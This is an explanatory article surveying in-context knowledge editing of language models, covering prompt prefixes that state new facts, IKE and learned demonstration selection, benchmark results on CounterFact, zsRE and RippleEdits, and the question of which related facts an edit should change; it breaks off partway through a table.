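# Stating New Facts in the Prompt: How Prefix Edits to Language Models Work and How Far They Carry

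## What does it mean to edit a fact through the prompt?

In-context editing is a form of knowledge editing, which makes a trained language model answer as if a new or changed fact were true. Someone states the fact in the text before the question, for instance "Imagine that Messi plays for Inter Miami". Many other knowledge editing methods change the model's internal numbers, but this one changes only the input text. The field exists because facts keep changing after a model's training ends, and retraining a large model to correct a handful of them costs far too much.

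### Weights and context

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It produces an answer by repeatedly choosing a next token based on these probabilities. The probabilities depend partly on the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. They also depend on the context, which is all the text the model is processing at that moment, including the question, any earlier conversation, and any standing instructions from a developer (the system prompt).

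Nearly all current models are transformers, stacks of layers with two main parts each. Attention lets the internal representation of one token take in information from other tokens in the context. A feed-forward network then processes each token's representation on its own. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, a paper on changing facts in the weights, write the step from one layer to the next as a sum:

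hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

Here h is a token's representation at layer l, a is what attention adds and m is what the feed-forward network adds. Suppose the text ends with "Messi plays for". The feed-forward contributions can push the next token towards "Paris", because training linked Messi to the Paris club. If an earlier sentence mentions Inter Miami, attention can carry that name forward and push the prediction towards it instead. The weights are the same in both cases, but the added sentence changes the sum.

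This division of labour is a simplification. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, review the evidence that feed-forward layers work like a lookup memory for facts, but they also cite researchers who doubt that such layers "store" knowledge in any ordinary sense. In-context editing depends little on who is right. It requires only that a model can recall some things without help from the prompt, and that text in the context can outweigh this stored knowledge, which papers often call parametric knowledge.

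### The edit as a triple and as a function

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Messi, team, Inter Miami). An edit replaces the object. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) writes this as (s, r, o → o*), so Messi's 2023 transfer is (Messi, team, Paris Saint-Germain → Inter Miami). The example comes from *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023).

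Cohen and colleagues distinguish between modifying a fact that the model already holds and injecting one that it lacks. The same edit can be either, depending on what the model has learned. If a model trained on text up to 2022 has learned that a player's club is Paris Saint-Germain, an edit naming a new club has to override that fact. The same model has no club to override for a player who turned professional last month. Some relations also take several objects at once, so a new sibling is added to the existing ones, whereas a new club replaces the old one.

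The sentence that states the new fact is the prompt prefix, p. Writing f for the original model and q for a question, the edited model f′ is

f′(q) = f(p + q)

where the plus sign means joining the two texts. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *RIPPLECOT*, define the edit in essentially this way, as the original model composed with a statement of the fact. Everything on the right-hand side is the old model. "The edited model" is therefore a manner of speaking, a name for the old model together with the habit of putting p in front of every question.

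Researchers disagree about whether stating a new fact in the prompt counts as editing. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, use the same procedure under the name "Prepend" and state that it is not a knowledge editing method. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, define editing by the change in the model's outputs, regardless of what causes it, so a prefix qualifies. They also call in-context editing closely related to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the two by purpose: retrieval supplements what the model can recall, while in-context editing is meant to override one particular fact and leave the rest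 unchanged.

### Four measures of success

If a model answers "Paris Saint-Germain" when asked about Messi's team, we can test a prompt edit by putting the Inter Miami sentence in front of four questions. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas for scoring the answers. In the simplified versions below, 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and each score is the average over all test questions of that kind.

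| Measure | Question | Wanted answer | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Which team does Messi play for? | Inter Miami | average of 1[f′(q) = o*], q being the direct question |
| Generalization | What is the name of Lionel Messi's club? | Inter Miami | average of 1[f′(q) = o*], q being a paraphrase |
| Locality | What is the capital of Poland? | Warsaw, as before | average of 1[f′(q) = f(q)], q being unrelated |
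| Portability | In which country does Messi live? | United States | average of 1[f′(q) = a*], a* being the answer that follows from the edit |

Locality, which many papers call specificity, compares the edited model's answers with the original model's, whether or not those were correct. If the original model gave Kraków as the capital of Poland, a perfectly local edit would preserve that answer. The question about Poland is also an easy test because it is unrelated to the edit. Harder tests ask about closer facts, such as Messi's birthplace or the club of one of his former teammates, where a prefix about Inter Miami might affect the answer.

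Testing a prefix edit also requires choosing whether to keep the prefix in place when asking unrelated questions. Yao and colleagues kept it and found locality a weak point of IKE, a method that puts worked examples into the prompt along with the new fact. Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, list the untouched model's score, which amounts to asking unrelated questions without the prefix. Both choices are defensible. An application that adds the sentence only when a question concerns Messi resembles the setting of Onoe and colleagues, while one that keeps it in a permanent system prompt resembles that of Yao and colleagues.

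Portability covers more than the table shows. Yao and colleagues test whether an edit survives an alias for the subject, whether it works in reverse (from the object back to the subject), and whether the model can take one step of inference from it. In one of their examples, the edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, so the city he lived in as a student should change from Dublin to Ann Arbor. The test is fair only if the model already has the connecting fact, so they dropped questions for which it did not. In the Messi example, his league follows from his club, but his country of residence follows only probably, since a player can live across a border. Cohen and colleagues call all the facts that must change with an edit its ripple effect, and deciding which facts belong in that set takes some judgment.

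Papers use these names differently. Wang and colleagues, for example, count logical consequences under "generality" together with paraphrases. It is also not obvious how to check that an answer equals o*. Pohl and colleagues compare three common procedures: testing whether each token of the target is the model's most probable next token, testing whether the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and letting the model write freely, then searching the output for the target. They found that the choice of procedure can change which editing method scores best. Searching free text can also produce false matches. In one of their cases, the prompt was "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", and the search found the target, Rome, in a later sentence about where De Gasperi was born.

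### Why researchers compare other methods with a prefix

Parameter editing, the main alternative, makes targeted changes to the weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced ROME, which locates feed-forward layers in the middle of the network by tracing which internal states matter most when a model recalls a fact. ROME treats a weight matrix W in such a layer as a memory, in which a key vector k, computed from the subject, retrieves a value vector Wk that encodes what the model will recall. To install a new value v, it adds (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk) to W, after which k retrieves exactly v. (This is the simplified formula used by Suresh and Hariharan (2026) in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*; the full method also weights the change by statistics from a text corpus.) MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), spreads the change over several layers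 and can insert thousands of facts together. MEND, from *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), starts from the gradient, the direction in which ordinary training on the new fact would move each weight, and uses small, pre-trained networks to turn it into a narrower update in a single step. AlphaEdit restricts methods like MEMIT to changes Δ for which ΔK₀ is practically zero, where the matrix K₀ holds the keys of facts to preserve, so that those keys still retrieve what they did before. Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Suresh and Hariharan found that this protection held for about 3,000 successive edits but weakened at around 5,000, and that AlphaEdit failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, whose layers are designed somewhat differently.

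A prefix is far simpler than these methods, which is much of its value as a baseline. It needs no training, no search for the right layer and no statistics gathered beforehand. It also works on models that outsiders can use only through an interface, without access to the weights. Cohen and colleagues could therefore try their "Imagine that" prefix on GPT-3, a closed model from OpenAI, while they ran the weight-changing methods only on open models.

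Onoe and colleagues give a subtler reason in their 2023 paper. A prefix can show how much a model can gain from the information itself. Suppose a method writes a new fact into the weights and the model fails a question about it. The method may be at fault, or the fact may not help with that question. Supplying the fact as text distinguishes these two cases. On a set of multiple-choice questions about new entities, GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion weights, chose correctly 34.1% of the time unaided and 60.0% of the time with a one-sentence definition before the question. Other methods can be judged by how much of this gain of about 26 points they recover. A method could also exceed it, since a model may make poor use of a sentence in its prompt. On some kinds of question, Liu and colleagues got better results by changing the weights than by putting the fact in the prompt.

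### An early case: definitions for unseen entities

The same group had used text in this way a year earlier. In *Entity Cloze By Date*, Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied what language models can infer about things that did not exist when their training ended. They collected about 2,100 entities that originated between 2017 and 2021 from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and labelled each with its year of origin. They then took sentences from the Wikipedia articles on these entities and blanked out a short span in each. In one sentence, they removed "DNA inside the cell" after "mRNA vaccines do not affect or reprogram".

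They scored each model by its perplexity on the missing words. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. A value of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The weights stayed fixed, and only the input varied. The model got either the sentence alone, the sentence preceded by the entity's definition (the first sentence of its Wikipedia article), or, as a control, the sentence preceded by the definition of a randomly chosen other entity. For the entities from 2020 and 2021, most or all of which were absent from the models' training data, the perplexities were as follows.

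| Model | Sentence alone | Random definition in front | Right definition in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 19.43 | 17.34 | 13.60 |
| BART-large | 28.79 | 33.74 | 22.00 |
| GPT-Neo | 33.36 | 45.92 | 22.33 |

The right definition helped every model. Any extra text might change the scores, so an irrelevant definition served as a control. BART and GPT-Neo did worse with the irrelevant definition, so their gains must come from what the right definition contains. T5 improved a little even with the irrelevant one, so more than a third of its total gain may have nothing to do with the entity. Definitions also helped less when the models already had something to recall. For popular entities, T5's score fell only from 13.02 to 11.04.

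These were small models by present standards, and the task was easier than the Messi edit in one respect. Defining something new, such as an mRNA vaccine, gives the model information it lacks, whereas telling it that Messi plays for Inter Miami contradicts an association that training stored in its weights.

### Limits that come with the method

The equation f′(q) = f(p + q) implies that the edit lasts only while the prefix p is present. In a new conversation without p, the output is f(q), the original model's answer, which again places Messi in Paris. This makes the edit easy to undo, since removing the prefix leaves no damage behind, but it also means that the model has not been updated in any lasting sense.

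The other limit is computation, because the model has to process p again with every question. This hardly matters for one sentence, but at ten tokens per fact, 10,000 facts would put 100,000 tokens in front of every question. Onoe and colleagues declined in 2023 to count the prefix as a solution to keeping models up to date because it scales so poorly. The context window, the maximum length of text that a model can take in, also limits how many facts the prompt can hold. Pohl and colleagues worked around this by keeping the edits in an external store and prepending only the four that best matched each question, which shortens the prompt but makes the answer depend on finding the right sentence first.

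## How are the prefixes worded, and does the wording matter?

The prefix p in f′(q) = f(p + q) can be any text that states the new fact. It can be one plain sentence, a request to imagine something, or several paragraphs of description. The table shows eight formats. Italicized words stand for the parts that change between edits.

| Format | Template | Filled-in example | What it asks of the model |
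|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | *Entity* is *description*. | An mRNA vaccine is a vaccine that carries genetic instructions for making a protein. | Nothing explicit; it only supplies information |
| Imagine | Imagine that *object* would have been *role*. | Imagine that Inter Miami would have been the club of Lionel Messi. | To suppose |
| Assume | Assume that *statement*. | Assume that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami. | To suppose |
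| New fact | New Fact: *statement* Prompt: *question* | New Fact: Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami. Prompt: Lionel Messi's club is | To accept an update |
| Acknowledge | Please acknowledge the following new facts and use them to answer the question: *statement* | The same request, followed by "Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami." | To accept an update |
| Pretend | Pretend it is true that *false statement*. | Pretend it is true that Lionel Messi plays for Real Madrid. | To play along |
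| World description | A system prompt: You live in a world where *statement*. *Further details* | You live in a world where Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami. He trains in Florida and … | To accept or play along, depending on whether the text presents the world as real |
| Marked tag | *Opening tag* *statement* *closing tag* | START FACT Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami. END FACT | Nothing explicit, unless training has given the tag a meaning |

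The right answer to "Which club does Messi really play for?" depends on whether the prefix introduces a supposition, a new fact or a pretence. After "Imagine that", a model that learned of no later transfer can sensibly answer Paris Saint-Germain, because a supposition doesn't change the real world. After "New Fact", the right answer is Inter Miami, and Paris Saint-Germain is right only for questions about earlier seasons. After a request to pretend that he plays for Real Madrid, a model should drop the pretence once the user sincerely wants the truth. The formulas for reliability and portability don't account for these differences.

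The "Imagine that" template comes from the study of ripple effects. Its designers added those two words because a changed fact can contradict stored knowledge. The grammar is stilted because they wrote one phrase by hand for each relation, such as "the mother of" a given person, which let a program insert any subject and object.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, also used the "Please acknowledge" wording, but to create two versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, a model told that Rihanna is a researcher and a model told that she is a lawyer should both say no when asked whether she is a singer. They used these pairs to test whether measures of honest explanation pick out the explanation that fits each version. They preferred a prefix to MEMIT partly because MEMIT accepts only edits in a rigid subject-and-object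 form, whereas a prefix can state almost anything, such as that a countertop is a fruit.

A world description can make the new fact more coherent, and different versions may produce different depths of belief, but it also makes testing harder. If the system prompt already says that Messi lives in Florida, the model may need hardly any inference to name his country of residence correctly. A tag, by contrast, adds almost no content. A model has little reason to give a home-made tag special weight, although training can teach it to trust whatever the tag encloses.

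### IKE and its three kinds of demonstration

A prefix can also include solved examples that show the model how to use a new fact. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) describes an early version, in which GPT-3 helped generate example questions for each edit. The edit should affect some of these questions and not others, and each came with an explanation of why the edit did or didn't apply. The prompted model then served as a teacher for training a model to behave the same way without the prompt.

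Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, studied such examples systematically. Their method, in-context knowledge editing (IKE), fills the prompt with three kinds of demonstrations, each consisting of a new fact, a question or unfinished sentence, and the desired answer. In the paper's example, the edit changes what the composer Sylvano Bussotti plays from opera to jazz.

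| Kind | Text after "Prompt:" | Answer shown | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | What does Sylvano Bussotti play? They play | jazz | Repeat the new object when the question matches the fact |
| Update | Sylvano Bussotti performs | jazz | Use the new object when the wording changes |
| Retain | The genre played by Fritz Kreisler is | violin | Keep the old answer when the question is about something else |

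The demonstrations come from edits other than the one the user wants to make. A prompt about Messi's club, for example, might begin with edits to other players' clubs. The actual new fact and question follow the demonstrations. If C stands for the demonstrations, the aim is to maximize P(o* | C, p, q) for questions within the scope of the edit. For all other questions, the model's probabilities should stay close to what they were without C and p.

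IKE chooses the demonstrations by similarity. A sentence encoder, which is a small language model, turns the target question with its old and new answers into a vector u, and each edit in a large collection into a vector v. The similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u||v|). IKE takes the 32 most similar edits and puts the closest match last, right before the target fact. It uses 4 copy, 12 update and 16 retain demonstrations, a ratio of 1:3:4. Models with a short context window got only 16 demonstrations.

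The main tests used CounterFact, a benchmark of 21,919 edits from the work on ROME. Zheng and colleagues tested on the first 2,000 and drew demonstrations from the rest. One edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The benchmark also includes questions about "neighbours", other subjects that share the old answer, such as Montesquieu, whose native language should remain French. This is a harder locality test than asking for the capital of Poland.

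An edit succeeds on a direct question or a paraphrase if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one, and on a neighbour if the old object is more probable. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on direct questions (D), paraphrases (P) and neighbours (N), 3 / (1/D + 1/P + 1/N), so one low rate lowers it sharply.

| Model and method | Direct (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Neighbours (%) | Overall |
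|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.2 | 15.9 | 83.2 | 22.0 |
| GPT-J, new fact alone | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 | 63.3 |
| GPT-J, IKE | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 | 89.6 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 100 | 99.6 | 78.5 | 91.5 |
| OPT-175B, unedited | 12.6 | 14.3 | 86.9 | 18.7 |
| OPT-175B, new fact alone | 99.6 | 94.1 | 32.3 | 58.1 |
| OPT-175B, IKE | 100 | 98.8 | 85.1 | 94.1 |

The new fact alone almost always changed the direct answer, but it also changed answers that should have stayed the same. On GPT-J, the success rate for neighbours fell from 83.2% to 37.9%. A simple explanation is that the models tended to copy the new object whenever a question looked similar. OPT-175B, which has about 30 times as many weights, had the same problem but made better use of the demonstrations, which brought its success rate for neighbours to within two points of the unedited model's.

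### What each kind of demonstration contributes

Zheng and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the GPT-J prompt.

| Prompt | Paraphrases (%) | Neighbours (%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full IKE, 32 demonstrations | 95.2 | 77.0 | 89.6 |
| Without copy | 96.9 | 73.9 | 88.6 |
| Without update | 73.8 | 83.4 | 84.4 |
| Without retain | 99.8 | 11.5 | 28.0 |
| Only 4 demonstrations | 83.5 | 67.5 | 81.5 |
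| 32 random demonstrations | 95.8 | 45.0 | 70.3 |
| Random order | 95.4 | 75.1 | 88.9 |

Copy demonstrations hardly matter, since GPT-J can repeat a stated fact without them. Retain demonstrations matter most. Without them, the neighbour score drops to 11.5%, far below the 37.9% for the new fact alone, because every remaining example shows the new object as the right answer. Without the update demonstrations, neighbours are preserved as well as in the unedited model, but the edit carries over to only 73.8% of paraphrases, fewer than with the new fact alone. The demonstrations therefore affect which prompts the edit changes, as well as strengthening it. The result for random demonstrations shows that they also have to resemble the target.

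The demonstrations made little difference on some tests. One test measures whether the new object also becomes more likely for unrelated questions about the same subject. The score is the object's probability under the edited relation divided by its average probability under other relations, so higher is better. The plain statement scored 2.3, IKE 2.1 and ROME 1.7. Zheng and colleagues also replaced the short facts with longer Wikipedia passages in 100 cases. IKE scored 75% on the edited questions and 73% on neighbours, against 65% and 64% for the passage alone. Its lead on neighbours was much smaller than in the main experiment.

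In another test, the model's task comes closest to accepting an update rather than supposing something. The researchers gave a model successive versions of a fact, such as the US president in 2010, 2017 and 2021, and then asked about the oldest. With IKE, the oldest answer kept 88% of the probability it had right after its own edit, compared with 0.08% with ROME. IKE keeps all the dated facts in the prompt, whereas ROME's successive changes to the weights can overwrite one another.

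These results come from older models, as GPT-J dates from 2021 and OPT-175B from 2022. In *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hossain and Kagal (2025) repeated IKE on a somewhat later model, Llama-2-7B, using zsRE, a benchmark of factual questions. The model nearly always gave the new answer, scoring above 0.99 on both direct questions and paraphrases. But it missed about three in ten follow-up questions (portability 0.71), and the edit changed many unrelated answers (locality 0.64). The developers of EasyEdit, the software used in the study, had reported 0.68 for portability and 0.69 for locality.

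Hossain and Kagal also printed some of the model's output under IKE, from a separate experiment with invented authors. When asked which genre one author writes in, the model began with the label "New Fact:", then repeated the fact and a rephrased question before giving the new answer. It was continuing the pattern of the prompt. A score based on probabilities or on a search for the target would not reveal this, but a user would notice it at once.

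### Learning which demonstrations to include

IKE puts the same number of demonstrations into every prompt, regardless of the edit's difficulty. In *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization*, Nafee, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that this can make edits fail, because too many weak retain demonstrations can cause a model to return to the old answer. Their method, DR-IKE, keeps the copy and update demonstrations and trains a small program to choose among the retain ones.

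The program gives every candidate a score and converts the scores into probabilities πᵢ that add up to 1. It keeps the candidates whose probability exceeds a threshold σ. During training, it adds them to the prompt one at a time, the most probable first, and queries the language model after each addition. The reward r is +1 if the model gives the new answer and −1 if it doesn't. Training then minimises

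L = −Σ rₜ log πₜ

which raises the probability of demonstrations that accompanied a success and lowers that of the others. If an addition turns a correct answer into a wrong one, σ rises to the highest probability among the remaining candidates, so that later prompts admit fewer of them.

On Llama-3.1-8B, DR-IKE used about three retain demonstrations per prompt instead of 16. Compared with IKE, success rose from 76% to 89% on direct questions and from 67% to 81% on paraphrases, but fell from 76% to 66% on neighbours. The time per query fell from 6.5 to 3.8 seconds. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, a closed model from Google, both the gain on direct questions and the loss on neighbours were larger, with direct success rising from 69% to 91% and success on neighbours falling from 57% to 46%.

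Nafee and colleagues tested an intermediate version that supports the claim about excess demonstrations more directly. When they ranked the retain demonstrations and kept only the better half, direct success on Llama rose from 81% to 86%, and results on neighbours improved slightly. On Qwen 2.5, direct success stayed at 84%, but success on paraphrases rose from 67% to 76%. The test set contained only 100 edits, so the five-point gain on Llama represents five edits. These results support some pruning but do little to establish the best number of demonstrations.

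DR-IKE had no incentive to protect neighbours, because its reward counted only the success of the edit. Wang and colleagues changed the reward in their 2026 method, MO-IKE:

r = 1[edit succeeds] − λ₁ · 1[paraphrase fails] − λ₂ · 1[neighbour fails]

With both λ set to 1, a prompt that passes all three tests scores 1, and one that makes the edit but fails the other two scores −1. The program can now pick copy, update and retain demonstrations in any order and choose when to stop. For each training edit, it tries eight prompts and learns to favour those that score above the group's average.

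On Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over five training runs, MO-IKE raised success on neighbours from DR-IKE's 41.0% to 63.4%. Direct success rose from 87.1% to 91.1%, while success on paraphrases fell from 79.1% to 77.7%. In a single run, DR-IKE scored 34.7% on neighbours, MO-IKE without penalties 50.0%, and the full method 57.7%, so most of that gain must come from the wider choice of demonstrations or other differences in training rather than from the penalties.

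One edit in the paper changes the language of the film director Ivan Ivanov-Vano from Russian to French. Under IKE, the model still answered Russian. Under DR-IKE, which discarded every retain demonstration, the model answered French, but it also answered French for Vladimir Smirnov, whose language should have stayed Russian. Under MO-IKE, it answered both correctly, even though the retain demonstrations included statements that Roger Vitrac and Christophe Moreau, who are both French, spoke Russian. In this case, the demonstrations seem to have worked by showing Russian as the answer, whether or not it was true of the person named.

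Researchers disagree about whether the order of demonstrations matters. Zheng and colleagues found that shuffling them lowered the overall score on GPT-J by less than a point, and Nafee and colleagues found that most outputs stayed the same. Wang and colleagues report direct success from 77% to 91% with random orders, against 96% for MO-IKE. Repeating the target edit two, four or eight times gave 77% to 79%, with no upward trend.

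Learned selection also has practical drawbacks. In one timing test, MO-IKE took about 0.8 seconds to choose the demonstrations and 0.1 seconds to generate the answer. All these methods also need a large collection of similar edits, which CounterFact supplies but someone with a single piece of news may not have. Nafee and colleagues found that zsRE and another benchmark contain fewer close matches, and on both, DR-IKE beat IKE by only three points on direct questions. However, the selector may not need retraining for every model. One that Wang and colleagues trained with Llama worked equally well on Mistral, a model from another company.

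### Comparing formats on the same model

Wang and colleagues also tested several formats on the same models and benchmark. The table gives CounterFact success rates (%) for direct questions, paraphrases and neighbours, in that order. "Step by step" is EditCoT, which has the model reason before it answers.

| Format | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| "Imagine that" | 55.3 / 25.7 / 34.3 | 91.0 / 75.3 / 31.3 |
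| Step by step | 70.5 / 43.5 / 29.9 | 86.1 / 76.5 / 24.6 |
| IKE | 78.0 / 68.0 / 52.0 | 98.7 / 94.7 / 46.3 |
| DR-IKE | 85.0 / 77.0 / 34.7 | 99.3 / 96.0 / 30.0 |
| MO-IKE | 92.0 / 79.0 / 57.7 | 98.3 / 94.3 / 53.0 |

The format makes a large difference on Llama-3.2-3B, where IKE beats "Imagine that" by 23 points on direct questions and 42 on paraphrases. On Qwen3-4B, released in 2025, the gaps shrink to 8 and 19 points, so adopting the stated fact depends less on the format. The newer model is no better at keeping the fact from spreading to neighbours, and it gets almost half of them wrong even with the best format. Both models are small, and much larger ones might behave differently.

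The ranking can also reverse. On UniEdit, a benchmark of 311,000 edits from many fields, "Imagine that" succeeded on 81.7% of direct questions with Llama-3.2-3B, and IKE on only 39.3%. Wang and colleagues interpret this as parroting, because "Imagine that" did far worse on paraphrases (22.7%) and neighbours (7.0%). But IKE was not much better there, at 27.6% and 11.0%. Demonstrations that help on CounterFact may help little on a more varied set of facts.

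None of these experiments isolates the effect of the words "Imagine that". IKE differs from that format in its label, its length and its many examples, and EditCoT adds a reasoning step. The ablations on GPT-J show that the choice of examples matters, but they don't show whether a model treats "Imagine that Messi plays for Inter Miami" differently from "New Fact: Messi plays for Inter Miami". A test of this would have to change only those opening words and keep the model, facts, questions and scoring fixed. Such control is needed because results for the same method vary widely between studies. IKE's success on direct questions from zsRE was 30% in tests by Nafee and colleagues, 64% in tests by Wang and colleagues, and over 99% in tests by Hossain and Kagal, each with a different setup and scoring method.

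## Which related facts should change, and do they?

To test whether a stated fact carries over to other facts, a researcher has to decide which other facts should change. For example, the prefix "Imagine that Paris were in Italy" doesn't determine the answer to "Which river runs through Paris?" The answer is still the Seine if the border has moved, but some river in Italy if the city has moved. A researcher who accepts only "the Seine" is assuming that the border moved.

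### Supposing a fact and hearing it as news

The same fact has fewer possible interpretations when the prompt presents it as news. "Paris now belongs to Italy" must mean that the border moved, because the city itself can't move. The past doesn't change, so the 1900 Olympics still took place in France. Parisians still speak French, at least for now, and the French government needs a new seat. If the prompt begins with "Imagine that" instead, the border may have moved last year or a thousand years ago. If it moved a thousand years ago, Parisians may well speak Italian, and perhaps nobody ever built the Eiffel Tower.

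The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1979 that we handle a supposition by considering the possible world that most resembles ours among those where the supposition is true. A world with a different border seems closer to ours than one in which two million people and their buildings stand on another river, so by this method the border should change, though it is less clear when the change would have happened. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, point out that such comparisons often give no answer. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country, and it is unclear what probability a model should then give to Obama being American. The same problem can arise with a modest edit, such as one saying that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, because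 there are many possible new addresses and little reason to prefer one.

Accepting a new fact requires belief revision, which means deciding which old beliefs to give up. Hase and colleagues cite the common principle of giving up the beliefs that explain least and carry the least information. They also cite W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian, who described beliefs as a web whose core is harder to overturn than its edges. Someone who learns that Paris is in Italy gives up a belief near the edge, about where a border runs, and keeps one near the core, that cities don't move. Edits to core beliefs are the hardest test of an editing method, but nobody has established which related beliefs should change with them. For example, if the Moon were made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts would have brought back cheese and called it rock.

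People who hear surprising news also consider who is telling them. Knowledge editing datasets usually leave out the source. A typical edit consists of the words "The Space Needle is in" and the new ending "London", with no date, cause or source, although a prompt prefix can include all three.

Some consequences are only probable. A biologist who learns that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate should revise the probability that it is venomous, but experts may disagree about the figure. Hase and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a world with known figures. They used Wikidata to generate a corpus of 204 million tokens, with fixed dependencies such as the one between a person's school and occupation. The right probability of an occupation is then

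p(occupation | person) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school | person)

where the sum runs over all schools. An edit to the person's school changes the last factor, and the formula gives a new probability for every occupation. The researchers also had to decide how strongly the new fact should count. In one setting, it had the weight of 1,000 observations.

They trained a small model on this corpus and then edited it by finetuning, which means training it a little further. The model gave the new fact every time. But when that fact should have changed a second answer, the model got the second answer right only 1% of the time. One edit gave a woman a different university, which in the invented world made politician her most likely occupation, but the model didn't make that inference. The experiment didn't test prefixes, and a model with 83 million weights is tiny by current standards. The experiment's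 advantage is that it has an exact answer key, which nobody has for the real world.

### How benchmarks settle the answer

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, call the missing assumption a deduction anchor, meaning the set of old facts that stay true throughout the edit. Everything that follows from the anchor and the edit together is the editing boundary:

boundary = B(A ∪ E)

Here A is the anchor, E is the edit, and B(…) is everything that follows logically from what is in the brackets. If the anchor is empty, hardly anything follows except paraphrases of the edit. For example, "Paris is in Italy" implies that the Louvre is in Italy only if we keep the old fact that the Louvre is in Paris.

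At the other extreme, the anchor contains every old fact that doesn't contradict the edit by itself. This includes both "The Louvre is in Paris" and "The Louvre is in France". But together with the edit, the first fact implies that the Louvre is in Italy, which contradicts the second. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so this anchor is useless too. A workable anchor has to contain some but not all of these facts, and a fact triple alone doesn't determine which ones.

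Liu and colleagues also put the sentence "City A is located near city B" before a question about A's country, using cities that are really in different countries. The model's probability for its top answer fell, and the drop appeared larger for models that reason better. Lower confidence is sensible here because either city might be the one that has moved.

Their remedy was to replace the bare fact with a description of an event that could bring it about. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023, answered related questions with greater certainty after an event description than after the fact alone, but greater certainty doesn't mean greater accuracy. GPT-3.5 wrote both the event descriptions and the questions about them, and some of the gain may come from answers already stated in the descriptions. A world description can also settle open consequences by stating them.

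Most benchmarks keep the bare triple and use hand-written rules to work out the consequences. Cohen and colleagues did this for RippleEdits, their benchmark for ripple effects. They chose 54 relations, such as mother, sibling and capital, and listed the other relations that depend on each. Changing a person's mother, for instance, can affect their siblings, aunts and uncles. A rule then determines the new answer. Under one rule, if z is the mother of s, the other children of z are the siblings of s.

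Applying these rules can involve an unstated choice. One of the paper's examples adds Nicholas Carminowe, a member of parliament, to the siblings of the musician Prince. Taken literally, the paper's rule that siblings have the same mother would change Prince's mother to Carminowe's. But the paper also uses this edit to illustrate which facts should stay the same, and there Prince's mother is still Mattie Shaw. Either answer would be consistent if Carminowe's family changed to match, and if the two are half-brothers, they need not have the same mother.

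Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe the same ambiguity for fathers in *ChainEdit*. If an edit makes A and B siblings, A may take B's father or B may take A's, depending on who adopted whom. The two updates can't both be true, so *ChainEdit* includes both in its rules and leaves the choice to the user.

### What RippleEdits tests

RippleEdits limits the problem by testing only facts within two steps of the edit. The table shows its six criteria applied to the edit that gives Prince a new brother.

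| Criterion | Example question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who are the siblings of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince, besides his existing brother John |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Member of parliament, besides singer |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe, besides Tyka Nelson |
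| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe, besides Tyka Nelson |
| Preservation | Who is a sibling of Prince other than Nicholas Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is the mother of Prince? | Mattie Shaw |

The first four criteria test whether the edit spreads far enough, and the last two whether it spreads too far. The two forms of compositionality differ in where the edit sits in the chain. In the first, the model goes from Prince to the new brother and then to a stored fact about that brother. In the second, it goes from the record label to Prince and then to the new brother, so the answer is the object that the prefix has just named. (Multi-hop questions can involve longer chains, but RippleEdits stops at two steps.)

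The edits form three subsets, which differ in whether the new facts are true and in how well known the subjects are.

| Subset | Edits | Source of the new fact | Daily views of the subject's Wikipedia page | Questions per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent | 2,000 | Real facts that entered or changed in Wikidata after July 2022 | about 190 | 26.8 |
| Random | 1,000 | False facts about subjects of every level of popularity | about 70 | 18.8 |
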